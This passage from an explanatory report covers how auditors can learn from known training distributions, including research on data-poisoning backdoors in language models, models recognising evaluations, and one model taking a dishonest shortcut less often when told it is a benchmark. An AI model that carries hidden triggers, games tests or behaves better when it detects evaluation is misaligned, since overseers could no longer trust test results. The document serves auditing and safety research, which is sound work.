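An auditor can also train a smaller model on the data first and check it for side effects. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them had the same effect on one with 14 billion. Among the datasets whose target behaviour all three language models had missed, 53% worked on all five of the other models tested. A side effect in a small model is therefore a good reason to look for it in a large one. The absence of a side effect is weaker evidence. The study kept only datasets that worked on the small model, so its results can't be used to estimate how many side effects appear only in larger ones.

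## What do models trained on fully synthetic tasks show?

Researchers can avoid any doubt about what a model learned before fine-tuning by writing a program that generates examples and training a new model on nothing else. They then know exactly which cases the model has seen. For simple tasks, they can also calculate the best possible answer, which lets them distinguish the model's mistakes from errors that no model could avoid. They can also change one feature of the data while keeping everything else the same.

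### Learning a random line

Garg and colleagues used such a program to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Their generator works like this:

1. Draw a list *w* of 20 random numbers from a bell curve. This is the hidden rule.
2. Draw inputs *x*, which are also lists of 20 random numbers, and compute *y* = ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ for each.
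3. Show the model the pairs (*x*, *y*) one after another, and train it to predict each *y* from the pairs before it.

Every sequence has a new rule, and 20 pairs are just enough to work it out exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. It was trained on 32 million rules, but using the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model wasn't just reusing a rule from training.

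Now suppose each *y* also contains some random noise. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and τ² the variance of the numbers in *w*. To get the lowest average squared error, a model has to answer with the average of all values *y* could still have, weighted by their probability given the pairs so far. This is the Bayesian predictor. When both the rule and the noise come from bell curves, it is the same as ridge regression, which picks the rule that minimises

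Σ (*y*_i − ⟨*w*, *x*_i⟩)² + (σ²/τ²) · ‖*w*‖²

The first term favours rules that fit the pairs. The second favours rules with small numbers, and it counts for more when the data is noisy. The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. Without noise, this becomes ordinary least squares.

In the simplest case, each input is a single number, τ² is 1 and σ² is 0.25. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the model has to predict *y* when *x* is 3. Then XᵀX = 1 + 4 = 5 and Xᵀy = 2 + 6 = 8, so ŵ = 8/5.25 ≈ 1.52 and the best prediction is 4.57. Least squares would give 8/5 = 1.6 and predict 4.8. Even the best predictor has an average squared error of 0.68 here, because two noisy pairs don't determine the rule exactly and the new *y* is also noisy. An evaluator who didn't know the generator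 might think a model with an error of 0.68 needed more training.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained models with this formula on inputs of eight numbers. When they varied the noise, the version of ridge regression with the correct value of σ²/τ² came closest to the model's answers at every noise level.

### When the best answer is the wrong prediction

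The best predictor depends on which rules the generator can produce. Suppose the training data had contained only two rules, *w* = 1 and *w* = 2, equally often. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under the second rule as under the first. The best estimate of *w* is then (1 + 7.4 × 2)/8.4 ≈ 1.88, and the prediction is 5.64 instead of 4.57. The model's answer therefore shows whether it learned the short list of rules or the general method.

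In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained models on fixed lists of rules, varying the length of the list. With up to about 64 rules, the models behaved as if no other rules existed, and they did badly on new ones. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression, which is the best predictor for rules they had never seen. The effect of more training on the same rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. It brought models below the threshold closer to the best predictor for the list, and models above it closer to ridge regression.

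An auditor who had the complete list of training rules, and assumed that the model had learned the best predictor for them, would have expected models above the turning point to do worse on new rules than they did. These models solved new rules almost as well as possible, but did slightly worse than they could have on the training rules. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the turning point, and larger models needed more rules to reach it. So even an auditor who knew the training data perfectly could not have fully predicted from it how a model would generalise.

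### The same answers by a different method

A model can match ridge regression on ordinary prompts without carrying out ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues point out that their comparison measures only outputs. They did prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, *could* carry out either ridge regression or gradient descent, which improves an estimate step by step. They also trained a small network to read intermediate results from the activations of trained models. It could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the estimated rule from around layer 12, the order in which a textbook calculation would produce them. This is some evidence that the models carry out such a calculation, but a model can contain a quantity without using it in the way a textbook would.

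Unusual prompts are a better way to tell methods apart. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) gave transformers noise-free problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. Going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference to accuracy, which should have kept improving if each layer performed a step of gradient descent. The squared error stayed about a million times larger than gradient descent can achieve. When they made the targets ten times as large, a 12-layer model's error grew by a factor of 100 million, while gradient descent stayed about as precise.

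*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) used prompts altered to force a particular wrong answer. If a transformer ran least squares internally, a prompt that fooled the transformer should fool least squares in the same way. Instead, the two gave quite different answers to prompts designed to fool the transformers, especially when the target answer was far from anything in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also reject the idea that equal performance implies the same method.

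In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), the output of a very small trained model closely matched the least-squares line. Unexpectedly, one part of the network supplied the slope, and the rest corrected the constant.

### Letters, operations and chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, August 2025) used a generator called DataAlchemy to test whether a model that writes such steps has learned to reason or only to imitate the steps in its training data.

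DataAlchemy takes a string of four letters and applies a sequence of operations. Operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. If the question is APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings, and the researchers can check every step automatically.

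They trained a very small model, with four layers, and tested it in three ways. The first was a change of task. When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, the model got every answer right. They then tested F1 followed by F1, after three kinds of training:

- If the training data contained the other three pairs (F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2), at most 1% of the model's answers were right.
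- If it contained only F1–F2, none were.
- If it contained only F2–F2, none were.

In one of the wrong answers, the model had been trained on F1–F2 alone and was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then applied F2, as in all of its training examples, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

The second test varied the length of the strings and the number of steps. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right, and often gave a four-letter answer. Models trained on a single number of steps also failed on other numbers of steps. The third test changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of changes increased, and insertions reduced it the most.

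Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two much larger models on DataAlchemy examples, to see whether the result applied beyond small models:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Operations only partly covered in training | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
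| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.1% | 0.2% |

They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

### Is it a fair test of reasoning?

Even a perfect reasoner could not answer some of the tests. Training only on F2 gives a model no information about what F1 means, and if noise replaces a letter in the question, nobody can tell what the original letter was. A score of zero on such questions doesn't distinguish reasoning from imitation. The first two kinds of training listed above are fairer because the examples contain everything needed to work out the answer, and the small model still failed.

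In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke made three other objections. First, he argued that the task is computation rather than reasoning because it has only one path to the answer, so models have no reason to stop, write "wait" and try something else, as reasoning models often do. Second, he thought the models were too small for the results to apply to large ones. Third, he objected that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do worse outside their own fields.

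The revised version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It includes models trained from scratch with 62,000 to three billion parameters, and the larger ones failed in the same way once the questions were far enough from the training data. But the researchers made the models larger without making the operations much more varied. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, models learned the general method only when there was enough variety, and larger models needed more of it. The tasks are very different, but this suggests that we shouldn't expect a bigger model trained on the same few operations to do better.

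The fine-tuning experiment has a similar weakness. Each large model trained on 24,000 batches of 128 examples, or about three million examples, and for the length test every example had exactly two steps. A model that always writes two steps after this training may just have learned what it was taught. The experiment doesn't measure whether the original model could carry out the same operations if someone explained them in English. Zhao and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on a new operation quickly fixed the failures, although they regard this as a patch.

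Goedecke's first objection is harder to answer with this generator. When some readers disputed his claim that reasoning requires language, he replied that the models under discussion do reason in language, so studying a model that doesn't is a poor substitute for studying them. His comparison with people matters less to an auditor, who needs to know when a model will fail whether or not a person would too.

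Other synthetic tasks have given more favourable results. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on four kinds of symbolic problem and found that they could handle new combinations when the training data included chains of thought. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a much broader generator than DataAlchemy, with 21 operations on strings. It trains on 200,000 examples with one operation and 200,000 with two, covering all 441 ordered pairs, and its main tasks have four or five operations. Failure on those tasks can't be explained by an operation missing from the training data or by every training example having the same number of steps.

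DataAlchemy provides good evidence that narrow training can teach a model a fixed sequence of steps, so that it writes a correct first step and then continues with the wrong one. An auditor who knows that a model was fine-tuned on one rigid format therefore has a reason to test other lengths and combinations. DataAlchemy is much weaker evidence about the limits of current models. The failures of small models don't show what the most capable systems of late 2026 cannot do, because those systems learn from far more varied data. Because that data is secret, outsiders also don't know which questions are new to these systems, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation hard to test on commercial models.

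### Text written from known articles

Researchers can also use known data to measure how much a model remembers. Random strings of bits have no pattern to learn, so if a model trained on them predicts them better than chance, it must have memorised some of them. *It's All Training* (2026) cites John Morris and others, who used this method to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 600 million parameters could store about 270 megabytes. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies and phone books. They also found that mixing seven parts useless text with one part useful text cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

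*It's All Training* itself applies the idea to ordinary knowledge. The researchers started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had language models write questions, reasoning and answers based on them, about 100 for each passage. The resulting dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens. They trained several models on it from scratch, without any web text. The largest has 13 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for each token.

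Questions about 500 subjects from the original articles tested the models' recall. Another language model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the article. For the largest model, the article supported 46% of claims, contradicted 10% and did not settle the other 44%. So about 82% of the claims the article could settle were right. That share was 79% for a model with 600 million parameters and 43% for one with 56 million.

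They then asked about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were not in the original set. The largest model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the set. When it answered, its accuracy on checkable claims fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model of similar active size declined 7% of the time and was 81% accurate, but its training data probably covered many of these subjects. The researchers had put refusals, corrections and hedged answers in about 20% of the training examples for recall, so the tendency to decline came at least partly from those examples.

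Control over the data also let them test the effect of the written reasoning alone. They retrained the 600-million-parameter model without it but kept the questions, answers and amount of training the same. The model's score on multiple-choice tests fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 41.8%. On open-ended tests it fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, with losses of 9 to 10 percentage points on tests of truthfulness and nuclear science. Recall of facts was almost unaffected. An auditor comparing two commercial models could not attribute such a difference to the written reasoning, because the models would differ in many other ways.

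What the model has and hasn't seen is less clear-cut here than with random numbers. A subject without its own article in the set may still appear in other articles, which may be one reason the model got 62% of checkable claims right. The language models that wrote the training text were also trained on other data, and could have added facts that were not in the articles. There is also no formula for the best possible answer to "What do you know about giraffes?", so the researchers can check whether a claim matches its source but not how close the model's answer is to the best possible one.

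## When do results from a known distribution hold for a deployed model?

Researchers who generate all of a model's training data know which questions are new to it, but outsiders can't know this about a leading commercial model. As of the end of 2026, they can read official summaries of its training data and a few company documents. For some other models, they can download the data itself.

### What developers disclose

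The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of each model's training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission intends the form as a minimal baseline, and companies can give less detail about data they licensed.

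The rule took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August 2026 the office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

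Compliance is uneven. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running survey by the Irish research group AIAL, had found 80 summaries by early December and graded 64 of them. It had found none for another 46 models that AIAL thinks need one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The highest grades went to open projects such as Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative.

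Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to summarize their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summaries must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, when developers collected it and whether it includes personal information. Developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing, and the law doesn't expressly require them to list individual works. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model.

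Elon Musk's company xAI objects even to this, arguing that rivals could learn what to collect from a partial account of its sources. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

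The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports AB 2013, thinks that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. It argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless the data is transparent. Under AB 2013, the developer has to say in a summary whether and why it cleaned the data, but readers would have to take its word for how well the cleaning worked.

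Companies sometimes reveal more about a single episode than any summary would. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that training in business skills had contributed to dishonesty in the previous model. But Anthropic chose what to include and didn't publish the data.

A few developers release their models' training data and code, including the Allen Institute for AI for OLMo and the research group EleutherAI for Pythia. Outsiders can run experiments on these models that would be impossible on a commercial one. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes restarting Pythia's training from the halfway point with harmful examples added to see what would change.

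Open data still leaves a lot unknown. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, and an auditor can't tell from a downloaded web page who wrote it or why. Open datasets can also include text from other language models whose training data is secret.

### Room for 250 documents

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues gives auditors strong reason to doubt that knowing nearly all of a model's training data is nearly as good as knowing all of it. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They followed a standard rule of about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens.

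They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, no model did so reliably. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

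The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

If the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model had published 99.9% of its training data, the missing 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, enough for more than 600 times as many poisoned documents as the attack needed. Publishing everything wouldn't necessarily help either. If the other documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read nearly two million for a 95% chance. Software could easily filter out gibberish, but a poisoned document that reads like ordinary prose would be much harder to spot.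 A poisoned page on a small website would probably belong to one of the 90% of domains that the developer doesn't have to name on the EU form.

The number 250 applies to a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Commercial developers also use far more data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the study used for its largest model. The experiment stopped before post-training, the stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In the tests on Pythia, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

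Later experiments have found that other behaviours require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor meant to make an AI agent take hidden actions. As in the earlier study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

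Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later training. They pre-trained models with up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents using only clean data. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, the largest agent carried out the attacker's command on most prompts with one type of trigger and about a tenth of prompts with another. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how many documents a harmful backdoor needs.

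In that study, larger models kept more of the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poisoning, which made models prefer one of two competing names. Post-training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. This may be because ordinary post-training examples can correct a general preference but almost never include a secret trigger.

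The effect of the known part of a training set can depend on the unknown part, and clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the prompt contains the name Michael. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and the model then answered 58.7% of the test prompts in German. When all the examples were poisoned, it answered none of them in German. An auditor who trained a model on only the poisoned examples might therefore conclude that they were harmless.

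### From testing to use

If the training data is mostly unknown, the auditor can still test the finished model. Whether the results hold in deployment depends on how much the test inputs differ from real users' requests, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

Suppose the auditor draws *n* independent inputs from a known distribution and the model never fails. Such a clean result has less than a 5% chance if the true failure rate *p* on that distribution is above roughly ln(20)/*n*, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that

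*p* ≤ 3/*n*

With 3,000 tests, the failure rate is at most 0.1%, provided the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and rephrased each 100 times, the number of independent tests may be closer to 30, which gives a bound of 10%.

Now let P(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in testing and Q(*x*) its probability in use. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as in testing, so that Q(*x*) ≤ B · P(*x*) for every *x*. If F is the set of inputs on which the model fails, then

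Q(F) = Σ_{x∈F} Q(*x*) ≤ B · Σ_{x∈F} P(*x*) = B · P(F) ≤ 3B/*n*

When B is 10, the bound after 3,000 tests rises from 0.1% to 1%. For a service that answers a million requests a day, this means up to 10,000 failures a day instead of 1,000. The true number could be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every failure happens on the inputs that became ten times as common.

| B | Bound after 3,000 tests with no failures | Tests with no failures needed for a bound of 0.1% |
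|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | none | 3 million |

A rare trigger makes B very large. Suppose one test input in a billion contains the trigger. The chance that it appears anywhere in 3,000 tests is three in a million. Attackers who know the trigger will use it on purpose, so one request in 1,000 might contain it once the model is deployed. The trigger is then a million times as likely in deployment as in testing, and 3B/*n* is 1,000. A failure rate can't be higher than 1, so the auditor learns nothing from this bound.

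If the test distribution never produces an input that occurs in use, there is no finite B. Two models could differ only on such inputs, with one always failing on them and the other never failing. They would give identical results on every test the auditor could draw, so more tests couldn't tell them apart. In a real example, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on four-letter strings, and it got every five-letter string wrong.

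The auditor can still bound the failure rate by treating the unfamiliar inputs separately. Let *a* be the share of requests in use that are more than B times as likely as in testing. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so

failure rate in use ≤ 3B/*n* + *a*

If 2% of users write in a language that the tests left out, and B is 10 for everything else, the bound is 1% + 2% = 3%. In the trigger example, *a* is 0.1% and B is about 1 for the other requests, so the bound is 0.2%. This is an average over all users, so an attacker with the trigger could still succeed every time.

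To use either formula, the auditor needs some knowledge of real requests. An auditor can easily compare how often each language appears in the tests and in use, but doing the same for whole prompts is almost impossible because most long prompts occur only once. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by drawing its tests at random from recent requests, which brings B close to 1 until users change what they ask. Outside auditors rarely have access to those requests. An auditor who knows the training distribution can draw tests from that instead, but B then measures how far real use has moved from the training data, and that difference may be large.

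### When the model recognises the test

Even a test with realistic questions can contain a detail that reveals it is a test, such as an invented company name or an overly convenient chance to misbehave. If a model detects the detail and behaves better, the auditor learns how it behaves in tests but little about how it behaves elsewhere. This can happen even if the provider doesn't falsify any answers.

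Recent models often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an auditor can't solve the problem by discarding the tests in which the model says it is being tested. Chinese models had almost no such awareness until recently, but Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that they nearly caught up with US models within a few months.

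The bound can take recognition into account. Let *r* be the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose that it never mistakes real use for a test, and that the tests it doesn't recognise are otherwise just like real use. Inputs that look real then make up a share 1 − *r* of the tests but all of the requests in use, so

B = 1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 80%, B is 5, and 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If *r* is 95%, B is 20 and the bound is 2%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. This is the same problem as with other inputs that the tests never produce, since no test input is free of signs that it is a test.

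A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the auditor also needs to know whether recognition affects what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried to measure this in a task that offered the model a dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt had an added line describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

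An auditor whose tests were as obvious as that line would have underestimated the rate of shortcut-taking about fivefold. Even the 34% may be too low, because the model could have recognized the test without the extra line. But this was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Still, the model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, which fits the idea that its good results on purpose-built traps don't carry over to other work.

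### Proving which data produced a model

Even if a developer published a complete dataset, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model came from that data or from something else. A proof of training would connect the two. One way to do this is to have the auditor repeat part of the training:

1. During training, the developer publishes a hash of every batch of data, the code, the random seed and the weights at regular intervals. Any later change to one of these would no longer match its hash.
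2. After training, the auditor picks some intervals at random. The developer hands over the data for each of them and the weights from its start.
3. The auditor runs those training steps again and checks that they produce the weights recorded at the end of the interval.
4. The auditor checks that the last recorded weights are those of the finished model.

Repeating 1% of the steps takes the auditor about 1% of the computing power used for training, but the developer also has to store many copies of the weights. Checking this small a share is enough to catch a large deception. If a fifth of the intervals used data that the developer didn't disclose, 20 random checks would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

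Repeating part of the training to check it works much less well when only a small amount of poisoned data was added. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia that switches the model's output to German, using runs of only 300 steps, while Pythia's full training takes about 142,000. An auditor who repeated 1% of the training in blocks of 300 steps would have only about a 1% chance of picking the block with the poison. Always checking the last few blocks would help, because clean training after the poison tends to weaken a backdoor. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and a few extra documents spread over many batches might stay within that tolerance.

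A cryptographic proof could cover every step without the developer having to reveal the data, but it would take a lot of computation. The AudiFair system needed 42 seconds for a proof about just 100 small decision trees. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the common estimate of six per parameter per token. If proving an operation took 1,000 times as much computation as performing it, the proof would take as much computation as training 1,000 such models.

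Even a flawless proof wouldn't check the contents of the data. If a developer had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents and recorded them honestly, every check would still pass. The proof also wouldn't show who wrote a document or whether the developer had the right to use it. Dishonestly chosen random numbers can hide a backdoor even when the data and the algorithm are correct, and harmless-looking data can have unforeseen side effects.

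The proof also covers only one set of weights. The company could fine-tune the model the next day, or use a different one to answer users. If training started from another company's model, the auditor would need a proof for that model as well. Training text written by another language model is a particular problem, because a proof can confirm that a developer trained on a file of number sequences without revealing that the model that wrote them had been instructed to love cats.
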